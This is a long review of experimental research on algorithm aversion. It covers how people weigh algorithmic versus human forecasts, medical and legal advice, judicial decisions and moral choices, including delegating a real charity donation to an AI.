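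Outcomes in medicine and investing are hard to predict, and the stakes are high. A patient or investor who turns down an algorithm may therefore seem to be responding to the stakes when she is responding to the uncertainty. A survey that compares cancer treatment with film recommendations doesn't show which of the two matters.

Dietvorst and Bharti found that, all else being equal, people favour the forecaster whose errors vary most. This also counts against one reasonable motive for caution, the fear of rare, terrible mistakes, which would lead people to prefer less variable errors. But the participants were making forecasts for modest rewards, and might feel differently about an error that could kill someone.

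The hope of perfection cannot explain everything either. In the larger of the 2015 airline studies, people thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right. Among those who held this view, 63 percent of those who had not seen the model perform bet on it, compared with 55 percent of those who had. So seeing the model's errors made even these people less likely to bet on it, although most still did.

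Another Chicago Booth article describes an experiment in which participants who learned that an algorithm usually fell short of their performance goal stuck with human forecasting, even when they believed the algorithm would do better. Dietvorst suggests that people treat human judgment as the default and ask whether the algorithm is good enough, when they should ask whether it is better.

### The belief that only people learn

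A mistake matters less if whoever made it will do better next time, and participants in four of the 2015 studies rated the human as better at learning than the model. Dietvorst and colleagues asked them to compare the two on a scale from 1 (the model is much better) to 5 (the human is much better). The averages were 3.67 to 3.91 for learning from mistakes and 3.63 to 3.85 for getting better with practice. Participants rated the model as better at weighing information consistently and avoiding obvious mistakes.

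Participants were right that the model would not learn, since it was a fixed formula, but they were too hopeful about their own learning. In the 206-person study, everyone made 15 practice predictions, saw the correct answer after each one, and missed by 29.1 percentiles on average. In the paid round that followed, they missed by 28.6. The model's error was about 22.6 in both rounds. Although they had barely improved, participants still rated themselves better than the model at improving with practice.

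The ratings show that people hold this belief, but they don't show whether it drives their choices. To test that, researchers would have to tell some participants that an algorithm learns and others that it doesn't, while keeping its record the same. Dietvorst told Chicago Booth that he had not studied how such preferences vary between types of algorithm, but that people might think a machine-learning system more likely to make near-perfect forecasts because it can improve.

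The studies from 2015 and 2018 used simple statistical models, and several of Logg's experiments used plain averages. None of these could explain an answer, respond to an objection or revise a forecast in conversation, as a language model can, which limits how far the older results apply today. An explanation that depends on algorithms being rigid may not apply to systems that seem flexible.

### When the money is invested

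Investing has a clear measure of success, and it can be used to test how much money people will give up for control. Schaap and colleagues varied the promised return (3 or 21 percent) and the level of control in an imaginary investment. The algorithm's return accounted for 26 percent of the variation in people's preferences, and the expert's return accounted for 20 percent. The level of control offered with either one accounted for only 1 to 2 percent.

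They repeated the experiment with 210 people who each received £1 to invest. Some options let participants cancel the investment at the last moment, while others went ahead without their confirmation. Returns mattered about as much as before, and control had no detectable effect. The average preference was 4.09 on a scale where 4 is neutral, so there was no sign of algorithm aversion or appreciation.

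This seems to contradict the studies in which people became willing to use a model once they could adjust its forecasts by two percentiles, but in those studies the alternative was their own forecast, and adjusting the model let them include some of their own judgment. Few people have a view on a one-minute stock trade, so they have little judgment to apply when deciding whether to cancel one. The high and low returns also differed by only 18 pence, and a veto over £1 is worth very little. People could still sensibly want a veto over their savings.

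Control mattered much more in the team's imaginary dating service, where an expert or an algorithm picked the match. It accounted for 13 to 15 percent of the variation in preferences, more than the accuracy of the match did. People also slightly preferred the human (d = −0.23), which fits the finding by Castelo, Bos and Lehmann that aversion to algorithms is stronger in subjective tasks. Logg's participants gave more weight to the algorithm when predicting attraction, but they were matchmaking for a stranger, while Schaap's participants were imagining their own date.

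Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, credits Germann and Merkle (2023) with the first paid experiment on the subject within economics. Their participants cared mainly about investment returns and had no strong preference between a human and an algorithm as financial intermediary. Antoniou also cites work by Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf in which information about an algorithm's performance made people rely on it more, though still too little. In the 2015 studies, such information made people rely on the algorithm less. Perhaps a summary figure reassures people in a way that seeing a series of misses doesn't.

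### Judging answers from chatbots

Antoniou then brought language models into a paid experiment, using a formula that separates two sources of aversion. A person may believe that algorithms are less able, or she may simply dislike using them. The gap between her ratings of a human's answer and an algorithm's answer of the same apparent quality is

w × (expected human ability − expected algorithm ability) + (dislike of algorithms − dislike of humans).

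The weight w is how much she relies on her expectations rather than on the answer in front of her. Suppose she expects economists to score 70 out of 100 and chatbots 60. If an answer is hard to judge and w is 0.5, her expectations create a gap of 5 points. If the answer is easy to judge and w falls to 0.1, the gap shrinks to 1 point. A dislike of chatbots would add the same amount, say 3 points, in both cases. So comparing easy and hard questions should show whether people doubt algorithms or dislike them.

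In March 2025, 349 people in Britain each judged whether five answers to economics questions were correct, earning 50 pence for every right verdict. Some questions had a mathematical answer, while others called for judgment, such as whether a rent freeze would ease a housing shortage. The answers were identical whether participants were told that they came from economists, told that they came from chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, or told nothing about the source.

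Labeling an answer as an economist's or a chatbot's made no detectable difference on either kind of question, so the formula had no aversion to divide up. The study had only about a 52 percent chance of detecting an effect of the modest size it tested for, but its margins of error make a large effect unlikely. On the judgment questions, they rule out an advantage for economists of more than about half an answer in five. On the mathematical questions, people accepted roughly half an answer more when they knew that an economist or a chatbot had supplied it than when no source was named.

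These participants could read each answer and reject it, so they never had to let a chatbot answer for them and accept the result. Antoniou suggests that aversion may matter more when people entrust a decision to an algorithm and may regret the outcome.

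## Scenario experiments on medical and legal decisions

Paid experiments can't involve real tumours or prison sentences, so researchers describe such cases and ask people how they would react, usually as the patient or litigant rather than the doctor or judge.

In *Let the Machine Decide*, Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) summarise six experiments on which tasks people will trust to an algorithm. People considered algorithms better than expert humans at analysing data and giving directions, and worse at hiring staff and recommending romantic partners. The researchers think the main difference is how objective a task seems, meaning whether it deals with measurable facts or depends on opinion or intuition. People doubt that machines have opinions or intuition, and Bigman and Gray trace the reluctance to let machines make moral decisions to a similar doubt.

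The way a task is described can change how objective it seems. In one experiment, participants could rely on an algorithm to predict a stock index after reading either that prices depend on numerical indicators or that feelings drive them. Some also read that algorithms can compose music and recognise emotions. Reliance was 0.22 among those who read only that feelings drive prices, and between 0.36 and 0.41 in the other three groups. Everyone had the same task, so the lower reliance reflects what people believed about the market and the algorithm.

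The two largest experiments used Facebook advertisements and reached over 56,000 people, compared with about 1,400 in the four online laboratory studies, according to Castelo and colleagues' journal abstract. In one, four ads offered either dating or financial advice, from either a human or an algorithm. The ad for human dating advice had more than three times the click rate of the ad for algorithmic dating advice, while the two financial ads did about equally well. In the other, which Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2020) describes, an ad for algorithmic dating advice drew more clicks when it included the claim that "objective, quantifiable data" was the best way to choose a date. These were real choices, but clicking required no commitment, and at most about 2 percent of viewers clicked on any of the first four ads. Facebook's software also helps decide who sees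 which ad, so the audiences may have differed.

Castelo and colleagues also found that people seem less willing to rely on algorithms when the consequences are more serious. But more serious tasks may also be less familiar, and familiarity itself affects trust. To learn why patients and litigants refuse algorithms, researchers have to keep the task the same and change one thing about who performs it.

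### Two readings of a refusal

A patient may turn down a program because she wrongly believes that a doctor is more accurate. If so, her refusal is a mistake that good evidence should correct.

She may instead want things that accuracy doesn't measure, such as a chance to put her side, reasons she can follow and someone accountable for the result. Legal theorists have long defended this demand. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, cite Lon Fuller, who argued that a court differs from other ways of settling matters because the affected party takes part by offering proofs and arguments. If people refuse algorithms because they lack these things, a hearing or an explanation should make people more willing to accept them even when accuracy stays the same, and people should also care whether the hearing is genuine.

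The two readings overlap. A hearing can bring out a fact that changes the verdict, so a litigant may ask for one to get a more accurate decision.

### Patients who think they are exceptions

Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, found that people were less likely to use health care from an AI than from a human, and would pay less for it, in both real and hypothetical choices. They attribute this to "uniqueness neglect", the worry that a machine will overlook how a patient differs from the average case.

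Five further studies tested that explanation. Longoni and colleagues first showed that people who see themselves as more unusual resist medical AI more. A statistical analysis then linked the resistance to the worry about being overlooked. In the last three studies, they changed the situation so that the worry should no longer apply, and each time the resistance disappeared. They described the AI's care as personalised in one study, made the patient somebody else in another, and had the AI only support a human's decision in the last.

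The study about other patients is the most informative. Someone who thinks every patient is owed a human being should want one for a stranger too, but participants were content to let the AI treat other people. This suggests they believed that the program may be right on average but would be wrong about them. Meehl's broken-leg example shows that such a belief can be correct, but it can't be correct for everyone. A program that errs in 3 percent of cases has the same error rate even if all its patients consider themselves exceptions. A patient with a rare disease has a better argument, because the program may have been trained on few people like her.

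The study in which a human made the decision is harder to interpret, because a doctor might notice what is unusual about a patient but can also be questioned and blamed.

Longoni and colleagues' participants preferred the human when the human and the AI had the same record, but clearly preferred the AI when they knew that it had the better one. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) complain that later papers cite the research as if accuracy made no difference. In their reply, Longoni and colleagues agree that being automated is one attribute that people weigh against others. For example, a patient might treat a human doctor as worth three extra percentage points of accuracy. If the doctor is right 90 percent of the time, she would turn down a program that is right 92 percent of the time but accept one that is right 95 percent of the time. Surveys that ask only whether she would "trust an AI" can't measure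 how much accuracy she would give up to have a human doctor.

An AI that learns a patient's own wishes might overcome the worry, even for grave decisions. Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, asked 15 people aged 40 or over to train an AI agent to speak for them if they could no longer speak for themselves. The agent then decided whether doctors should try to restart the person's heart in five imagined situations, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life. Participants agreed with its decisions 86.7 percent of the time. Earlier research that Sim and colleagues cite found that human proxies misstate a patient's wishes in about a third of cases.

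The two figures aren't comparable, since the 15 participants had just told the agent what they valued and could see what it chose. Agreeing with an agent is also different from giving it authority. Some participants wanted it only to prompt reflection or to help defend their wishes, and others would let it act as a proxy if a human signed off.

### The same advice under a doctor's name

People may also resist medical AI because they overestimate how well they understand doctors' decisions. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, attribute the resistance partly to the feeling that algorithms are black boxes and partly to the illusion that human medical decisions are not. For example, a patient may watch a dermatologist examine a mole without being able to say which features the dermatologist would find worrying.

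This finding makes it harder to defend refusing an algorithm as a demand for reasons. If patients needed to know the actual grounds for a diagnosis, they would be dissatisfied with many doctors, but they seem content to feel that they could follow the reasoning. Some of that comfort is justified, though, because a patient can ask a dermatologist to explain the diagnosis of her own mole and get an answer.

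Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed 2,280 people the same four exchanges about colonoscopy, agoraphobia, acid reflux and giving up smoking, to test the effect of the advice's stated source alone. ChatGPT had drafted the answers and a physician had edited them. Participants read that the advice came from a physician, an AI or both, depending on their group.

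In the first study, with 1,050 people, those who saw the AI label rated the advice as less reliable (d = −0.28) and less empathetic (d = −0.27) than those who saw the physician label, but just as easy to understand. The second study, with 1,230 people chosen to resemble the British population, repeated these results. Its participants also said they would be less willing to follow the advice when an AI was involved, by at least 0.31 standard deviations.

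At the end of the second study, participants could save a link to the service that had supposedly written the answers. About 19 percent did so when the service offered a physician, 19 percent when it offered an AI and 23 percent when it offered both, and these differences could be due to chance. The preference for physicians didn't appear in this measure, which was the closest in the study to a real choice, although saving a link may show only curiosity.

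The lower ratings may be reasonable even though everyone read the same words. Participants had no accuracy figures, and patients who can't check medical advice themselves can sensibly treat a medical licence as a clue to whether it is right. Concern about accuracy doesn't explain the empathy ratings as easily. A reader who finds a sentence warmer because a human supposedly wrote it is responding to the idea that somebody cares about the patient.

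Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, tested whether the preference for a human grows with the danger. They told 1,502 American adults that advice came from a nurse, a specially trained "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. Participants rated the advice's credibility from 1 to 5, and the average was 3.53 for the nurse, 3.13 for the AI nurse and 3.21 for ChatGPT. The nurse's lead was no greater for advice about chest pain than for advice about eating eggs on a low-cholesterol diet. This is consistent with the benchmark if people's beliefs about accuracy are the same in both cases, but the two scenarios differ in subject as well as danger, so they are a weak test of whether stakes matter.

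The content of the advice mattered about as much as its source. All of the advice was accurate, but half the participants read advice that went against common expectations, such as treating chest discomfort as acid reflux because other facts made a heart attack unlikely. They found it less credible, by 0.20 points in the diet scenario and 0.48 in the chest-pain scenario. This caution is reasonable, because a needless trip to the emergency room wastes an afternoon, while an untreated heart attack can do permanent damage. When a mistake could cause irreversible harm, people may favour the safer advice rather than the human adviser.

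Other evidence does suggest that severity matters. *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Miles and colleagues in which people were less keen on chatbots for severe conditions, though the anonymity might suit sensitive ones.

The preference for a human also varied with people's views of medicine. Landrum and colleagues found that participants who were more sceptical of doctors tended to think the AI nurse was more competent (a correlation of 0.18). They may see an AI as a way to avoid the medical profession, whether or not they have a view about the AI's accuracy.

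### Chatbot answers with the source hidden

People often prefer a chatbot's answers when they aren't told who wrote them. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions that patients had posted on HealthTap, a website where doctors reply. They had the language model GPT-3 answer the same questions, and four physicians graded its answers. The physicians put 56 percent in the high-accuracy group. For the other 44 percent, they mostly answered "maybe" or "no" when asked whether each was accurate.

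In one experiment, 98 people tried to tell the doctors' answers from the AI's and were right about half the time, no better than guessing. In another, 96 people who didn't know the source of the answers judged 95 percent of the AI's accurate answers to be valid, along with 87 percent of its doubtful ones and 81 percent of the doctors'. They were also about as inclined to follow the AI's doubtful advice (3.85 on a five-point scale) as the doctors' advice (3.68).

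The doctors' answers did not set a very high standard, however. They were quick replies on a website, sometimes with spelling mistakes, and participants found them harder to understand. Physicians who graded all the answers without knowing the source found no significant difference in accuracy between the doctors and the AI, so it wasn't foolish to rate the AI's answers as highly as the doctors'. Worryingly, though, participants accepted nearly nine in ten of the answers that physicians had doubts about.

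Current models make far fewer mistakes than GPT-3, but whether a reader notices one depends largely on her medical knowledge. In *But it sounded confident*, participants often recognised inaccurate chatbot advice but could miss errors, particularly when the condition was ambiguous or seemed low-risk. Disclaimers made them only modestly more willing to seek a second opinion, and they thought the chatbot sounded confident even when its wording was tentative. A patient can reasonably check less when little is at stake, but she has to judge the stakes from symptoms she may also misread.

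Labels also affect the judgments of people with medical training. Physicians in Shekar and colleagues' study rated the AI's answers lower than the doctors' when they knew which were which, although the physicians who graded the answers without knowing the source were mostly different people. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, mental health clinicians guessed authorship no better than chance but gave higher ratings to the answers they believed an expert had written. They may have been biased towards experts, or they may have assumed that any answer they liked was an expert's. Assigning the labels at random, as Reis and colleagues did, avoids this ambiguity.

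People can therefore rate advice lower when it is labelled as AI-written and still prefer AI-written advice when they don't know its source. Reis and colleagues tested the label's effect by attaching different labels to the same text. Shekar and colleagues hid the source, so participants judged only the text. Someone who asks a chatbot about her symptoms reads the AI's text knowing where it came from, so her reaction depends on which effect is larger. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a review of many such comparisons, reports that readers often judged the models' answers more complete or helpful than physicians', especially on general questions, though physicians did as well or better on some specialised ones. OpenAI says that hundreds of millions of people ask ChatGPT health questions each week, so the label evidently doesn't deter everyone.

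### Legal advice from a chatbot

In an experiment, Schneiders and colleagues took 18 questions about British traffic, planning and property law, based on ones people ask online, and obtained answers from ChatGPT and from lawyers. Each of 100 participants read nine answers from ChatGPT and nine from lawyers, and rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on each.

| Group | ChatGPT's advice | Lawyers' advice |
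|---|---|---|
| Source hidden (50 people) | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| Source shown (50 people) | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Source hidden, repeat study (78 people) | 7.08 | 6.82 |

Participants preferred ChatGPT's advice to the lawyers' when the source was hidden (d = 0.41 in the first study and 0.24 in the repeat). When they knew the source, the preference shrank to 0.12 points, which could be due to chance. Naming the source therefore seems to have removed the preference for ChatGPT without creating one for the lawyers. The statistical evidence that the label made this difference is weak, but the preference with the source hidden appeared in both studies.

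Confidence in the advice does not show that the advice was good. One question concerned a father's ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". ChatGPT accepted this garbled name and explained what the section prohibits. The lawyer worked out that the ticket probably came under the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984 and explained what that act covers. In another case, ChatGPT advised a homeowner to obey the council's ruling on the colour of a fence, while the lawyer explained that planning permission usually depends on a fence's height rather than its colour. A layperson could easily prefer ChatGPT's smoother answer in both cases. The lawyers were also unpaid and had been asked to be brief, so a paying client might get better advice.

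In a third experiment, 110 people told the two kinds of advice apart more often than chance. Participants in the first two may therefore have suspected which answers came from ChatGPT and preferred them anyway, which is hard to reconcile with a general dislike of algorithms. It is only weak evidence against the idea that people want a hearing, because legal advice can be ignored, unlike a verdict.

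### Human and algorithmic judges

Yalcin, Themeli and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms*, found that people trust human judges more than algorithmic ones and are more willing to go to court when a human will decide the case. Trust in the algorithm was lower for emotionally complicated cases than for technically difficult or simple ones, which matches the split between subjective and objective tasks. People may think that a machine will misjudge a bitter family dispute, or they may want a person to listen to them.

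Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia tried to separate the factors that make a trial seem fair. In two experiments, Americans read about a consumer dispute, a bail decision or a criminal sentence and rated the fairness of the procedure as observers, not as defendants. The researchers varied whether the judge was a human or an algorithm, whether the person in the case had a hearing and whether people could understand the judge's decision.

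Participants rated human judges as fairer than algorithmic ones. A hearing raised the ratings of both kinds of judge, so people didn't regard speaking to a machine as pointless. Hearings and understandable decisions also narrowed the gap, and an algorithmic judge that offered them could seem as fair as a human who didn't. The researchers call this "algorithmic offsetting". This approach would be useful where human officials decide cases from documents without meeting anyone. Where defendants already get a hearing and reasons from a human judge, an algorithm would have to offer something more to seem as fair.

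These results support the reading that people want a fair procedure, but beliefs about accuracy also seem to matter. In an exploratory analysis, beliefs that human judges are more accurate and thorough explained more of the gap in perceived fairness than beliefs that they understand the litigant or give her a voice. Chen and colleagues infer that proof of an algorithm's superior accuracy might eventually close the gap. The direction of cause is uncertain, though, because someone who finds a robot judge offensive may rate its accuracy low for that reason.

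Reasons can also make a decision easier to correct. In *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, Metikoš and Van Domselaar (2025) argue that litigants have a right to an explanation so that they can contest the decision. A defendant who learns that a judge refused bail because of an old conviction can show that the conviction belongs to someone else. Without reasons, she wouldn't know what to challenge. This applies to human judges, machine judges and the risk scores that some courts already consult.

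### Whether a human signature is enough

If people want someone to be answerable for a decision, they should feel better about an algorithm when a human has the final say, and they should care how carefully that human reviews its recommendation. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) tested both predictions in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*. Their 7,651 participants evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human judge, an algorithm, or a human reviewing an algorithm's recommendation.

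The human reviewer eliminated the fairness gap even when the review was minimal. This is hard to explain as a considered view about accuracy, because a judge who barely looks at a case will catch few errors. It fits a wish for someone to be formally answerable, since participants gave little weight to whether the judge did the work that would make her answerable in practice. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which a nominal reviewer makes a flawed system look legitimate. The gap closed completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals, possibly because people with less confidence in judges are less reassured by a judge's approval.

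Human involvement reassures people less reliably in medicine than in court. Reis and colleagues' participants rated advice from a physician and an AI together no better than advice from the AI alone. The difference may depend on who makes the final decision. In the court experiments the judge did, while the label in Reis and colleagues' second study described a chatbot's answer that a doctor had revised. Longoni and colleagues' patients stopped resisting AI when it only supported a human's decision. Reis and colleagues also cite a study in which people trusted a human and an AI working together more once they were assured that the human would decide.

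But *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an experiment with 1,276 adults, found a loss of trust even when a doctor stayed in charge. Participants who read that a physician used AI rated that physician as less competent, trustworthy and empathetic than those who read nothing about AI. Willingness to make an appointment was 3.61 points when AI wasn't mentioned, 3.16 when it helped with diagnosis, and 3.32 when it only did administrative work. Worries about the accuracy of AI's medical judgments or the fairness of the procedure don't explain why patients would mind administrative AI. Software that books appointments doesn't affect the diagnosis, and the doctor is still as free to listen, explain and take responsibility. Participants may have taken any mention of AI as a sign that the doctor cuts corners.

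## Experiments on moral decisions

Psychologists usually call a decision moral when it can harm people or limit their rights, and often nobody can show that one answer is right. One example is a hospital deciding which of two patients gets the only available liver. People who judge these decisions without having to make them strongly object to machines making them. But when people have to make such a decision themselves, some are glad to hand it over, and more of them will hand it to an AI than to another person.

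### Machines and matters of life and death

The objection is clearest in Bigman and Gray's *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018). Participants in the United States and Canada read about either a human or a machine making a grave decision, and rated from 1 to 5 how acceptable it was for the human or machine to have that role.

| Decision | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices on the road | 4.33 | 2.80 |
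| Parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery on an injured child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| The same surgery, after which the child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |
| Drone strike that misses a terrorist and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |

These gaps are large. The driving gap is d = −1.60, compared with about −0.3 when Reis and colleagues labelled medical advice as coming from an AI. In the surgery and drone experiments, the human and the machine made the same choice with the same outcome, so those gaps can't be explained by an expectation that the machine would perform worse. Participants may have expected the machine to drive worse or release the wrong prisoners in the other experiments. A machine whose decision saved the child got about the same rating as a doctor whose decision led to the child's death, although the two ratings come from separate experiments.

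Some of the wording favoured the humans. The parole board included legal and mental health experts, while the alternative was a supercomputer for "calculations, estimates, and decision-making". The first drone story described the machine as "totally lacking in emotional compassion". Bigman and Gray repeated that experiment without the phrase, and the gap was nearly as wide (2.77 against 1.65).

They think people object because machines seem to lack a complete mind. They asked about two parts of a mind, agency (the ability to think and plan) and experience (the ability to feel). Participants gave the parole computer 2.73 out of 5 for agency and 1.20 for experience, compared with 3.88 and 3.70 for the board. In a statistical analysis, these differences accounted for part of the gap in acceptability, and for nearly all of it in some experiments.

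That analysis can't show that seeing less mind causes the objection. Bigman and Gray also tested this directly by having 240 people listen to a medical computer speak. When it had an expressive voice and described itself as having emotions, its experience rating rose from 1.14 to 1.95, but its acceptability rose only from 2.29 to 2.43, which could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that a machine with feelings may unsettle people, which would cancel any gain. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) reports that people judge machines more as they judge humans when they see more agency in the machine, but not when they see more experience. The perceived ability to think is therefore a better-supported explanation than the perceived ability to feel.

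### A doctor with a computer, or a computer with a better record

People were much more willing to involve the computer when it only gave advice. Bigman and Gray asked 100 people who should decide about the child's surgery. Four chose the computer, 32 chose the doctor alone, and 64 chose the doctor with advice from the computer. It is harder to explain why 32 people rejected even the computer's advice, since the doctor could have ignored it.

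A better success rate also made people more willing to choose the computer, at least when they could compare it with the doctor's. Another 201 participants chose between the two. When both made successful decisions 75 percent of the time, 7 percent of participants chose the computer. When the computer's rate was 95 percent and the doctor's was still 75, 72 percent did. The other 28 percent chose the doctor despite a failure rate of 25 percent rather than 5, which is algorithm aversion in the strict sense.

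The effect disappeared when each participant judged only one decision-maker. Participants read that doctors succeed 75 percent of the time on average, then rated either a doctor or a computer with a success rate of 75 or 95 percent. The higher rate made no detectable difference, and participants still rated the doctor higher than the computer (2.94 against 2.49). People may therefore be more resistant when asked whether a computer should make a decision than when asked to choose between a computer and a less accurate doctor, even if they see the same figures.

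### Objecting to the arithmetic

Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) offer a different explanation in *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs*. They propose that people expect an algorithm to pick a measurable goal and pursue it regardless of anything else, and that they find this wrong when values conflict. For instance, a program that maximises years of life per euro would never pay for an expensive drug for a rare disease, while a human official might feel that the patient is owed something anyway.

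In one of their experiments, 706 people imagined being customers of a health insurer that was replacing an employee with an algorithm for one of seven decisions. They rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to switch insurers. The average was 1.81 if the algorithm chose who received advertisements and 3.38 if it chose which prescriptions to cover. Averages tended to be higher for decisions that people connected more strongly with right and wrong. The correlation was strong (0.93), though it was based on only seven averages.

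Dietvorst and Bartels tested whether people object to a machine making a decision or to the way the decision is made. They told some of 1,605 participants that whoever decided on prescriptions would weigh only measurable costs and benefits.

| Who decides which prescriptions to cover | Wish to switch insurers (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Employee | 2.10 |
| Employee trained to weigh only measurable costs and benefits | 2.66 |
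| Algorithm | 2.91 |
| Algorithm trained in the same way | 3.08 |

The training made the employee much less acceptable but the algorithm only slightly less so, presumably because people already assumed that an algorithm works this way. The gap between the two fell from 0.81 to 0.42 points, so about half the objection to the algorithm seems to concern its method. The rest remains even when the employee uses the same method.

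These researchers also separated moral conviction from stakes, which usually rise together. They asked about 400 people to consider six choices between two groups, such as which group gets shop coupons, which gets its electricity back first after a storm, and which a helicopter rescues from a flood. Participants read that a human and an algorithm would be equally accurate. They then rated their preference between the two, how much the choice involved their moral convictions, and how important, costly and high-stakes it was.

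People with stronger moral convictions about a choice preferred the human more strongly, even after the researchers controlled for how important they thought the choice was. Importance had no detectable effect once the analysis included moral conviction and the type of choice. This fits the benchmark, under which higher stakes alone are no reason to prefer a human who is equally accurate. It also means that someone who refuses to let an algorithm direct a rescue helicopter may be reacting to a question of right and wrong rather than to the size of the possible loss. But the evidence is correlational, and six imaginary choices are too few to separate moral conviction cleanly from importance.

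### Blame for the person who delegates

*Rage against the machine* (Gogoll and Uhl, 2018) reports an experiment on delegating tasks that affect third parties. People hesitated to give such tasks to a machine, and observers took a fairly critical view of those who did. Neither trust in the machine nor its perceived usefulness explained the pattern, so Gogoll and Uhl concluded that people dislike the use of machines in the moral domain as such.

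Once something has gone wrong, though, a machine can protect the person who chose it. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, had participants solve ten visual puzzles in five minutes. Each participant then chose whether their own score or a delegate's would determine another player's pay. For some the delegate was another participant, and for others an algorithm the researchers had programmed to make as many errors as the people in the room. Afterwards, the other player could raise or cut the pay of whoever had made the choice.

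When the delegate did well, it made no difference whether it was human or machine. When it did badly, people who had delegated to a machine were punished less than those who had delegated to a person. The affected players may have thought that the delegator had less control over a machine's failure, a possibility that Feier and colleagues raise in advance. Tariq and colleagues' finding that people condemn an algorithm's mistakes more harshly than a human's is compatible with this result, because it concerns blame for the algorithm rather than for the person who relied on it, and only that person can lose pay.

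Participants didn't seem to anticipate this advantage, since they were no more likely to delegate when the delegate was a machine. They mostly chose what they expected to be best for the other player.

### A real donation to give away

The largest experiments on delegating a moral decision put participants in charge of a real donation. Hüholt and Szech (2026) enrolled 5,639 people for *Trusting machines with morality*. The first study had 800 participants, mostly students in Karlsruhe, and the second recruited from the general population of Germany and the United States.

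Participants read about two charities that the evaluator GiveWell rates among the best. By default, $5 would go to the Against Malaria Foundation to buy a net protecting one child. Participants could step in and instead send $7 to Helen Keller International to give seven children vitamin A. The researchers carried out the decisions of about one participant in ten.

Before choosing, half of the participants could delegate the decision to an AI, and the other half could delegate it to another participant, whose own choice would then count for both of them. People who delegated would never learn which charity got the money. The researchers did not tell participants how the AI worked or how good it was.

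| Situation | Delegated to the AI | Delegated to another participant |
|---|---|---|
| First study | 17.0% | 6.8% |
| Second study, all participants | 27.8% | 18.3% |
| Second study, imaginary donation | 25.9% | 20.7% |
| Second study, real donation | 29.7% | 15.9% |

In every row, more people delegated to the AI than to a person, and the gap grew from about 5 points when the donation was imaginary to 14 when it was real. Hypothetical answers understated how many people would turn to the AI and overstated how many would turn to a person. The two versions also differed in that people with an imaginary donation never had to pick a charity, even if they kept the decision.

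Some participants may have avoided the human delegate so as not to burden a stranger. In a follow-up with 592 Americans, Hüholt and Szech told one group that the other person had already chosen and would have nothing more to do. This made no difference. With the explanation, 11.6 percent delegated to the person, compared with 11.0 percent without it and 18.6 percent who delegated to the AI.

The researchers also expected people to delegate more when the decision felt worse. In the first study, half the participants chose which of two donation vouchers to destroy, while the other half chose which charity should receive money. The harsher wording had no significant effect: 16 percent delegated to the AI with it and 18 percent without it. Delegation was more clearly linked to how difficult people found the choice. In the second study, 41 percent of those who found it very difficult delegated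 it, compared with 17 percent of those who found it very easy.

Most people kept the decision in every version, so the results don't show a general wish to let machines make moral choices. The human delegate was also another participant with no special knowledge, and more people might have delegated to a charity expert. Children's lives depend on both charities, but little was at stake in choosing wrongly because both are excellent and a participant who picked the worse one lost only the difference between them. Handing over that choice is very different from letting a machine decide on a child's surgery.

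### Relief, and the reasons people give for it

Responsibility shifting means delegating a decision in order to bear less blame or guilt for it. Hüholt and Szech build on experiments by Bartling and Fischbacher, in which people who passed a selfish decision to someone else were punished less for it. Delegating can also spare people regret and protect their self-image, even if nobody is watching.

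The donation experiments fit this account. People who delegated rated their responsibility about 0.76 points lower on a five-point scale than people who decided for themselves, and a further 0.24 points lower if they delegated to the AI. But people who already feel less responsible may be more willing to delegate. By contrast, in a game that Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018) describe in *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, two players jointly decided how to divide money with someone else, and people felt as responsible and as guilty with a machine partner as with a human one. The results may differ because people in this game shared the decision instead of giving it away entirely.

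In the first donation study, 68 people delegated to the AI and 27 to another participant, and their written explanations suggest why more delegated to the AI. Thirty people wrote that the AI would make a better decision, while only one wrote that about the other participant. Almost equal numbers said they wanted to hand over responsibility, 13 of those who delegated to the AI and 12 of those who delegated to a person.

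People who hoped for better judgment from the AI had no evidence that they would get it. The AI was a neural network that Hüholt and Szech had trained on the choices of participants who decided for themselves, so it imitated the same strangers these people would have been less willing to trust.

Hüholt and Szech argue that some of this confidence is self-serving. A person who wants to escape a hard choice can't easily claim that a random stranger will choose better, but she can tell herself that about an AI, because she doesn't know how good it is. If so, people should think more highly of AI when a real decision is weighing on them and an AI is available to take it. The researchers asked everyone in the second study how well AI can make moral decisions:

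| Average rating of AI's ability (1 to 5) | Imaginary donation | Real donation |
|---|---|---|
| Could delegate to the AI | 2.63 | 2.81 |
| Could delegate to another participant | 2.47 | 2.47 |

Ratings rose only when the donation was real and the delegate was an AI. The researchers assigned people to groups at random, so the rise can't come from AI enthusiasts choosing to delegate. But the rise was small (d = 0.17), and even the highest average was below the midpoint of 3, so the typical participant still doubted that AI makes good moral decisions.

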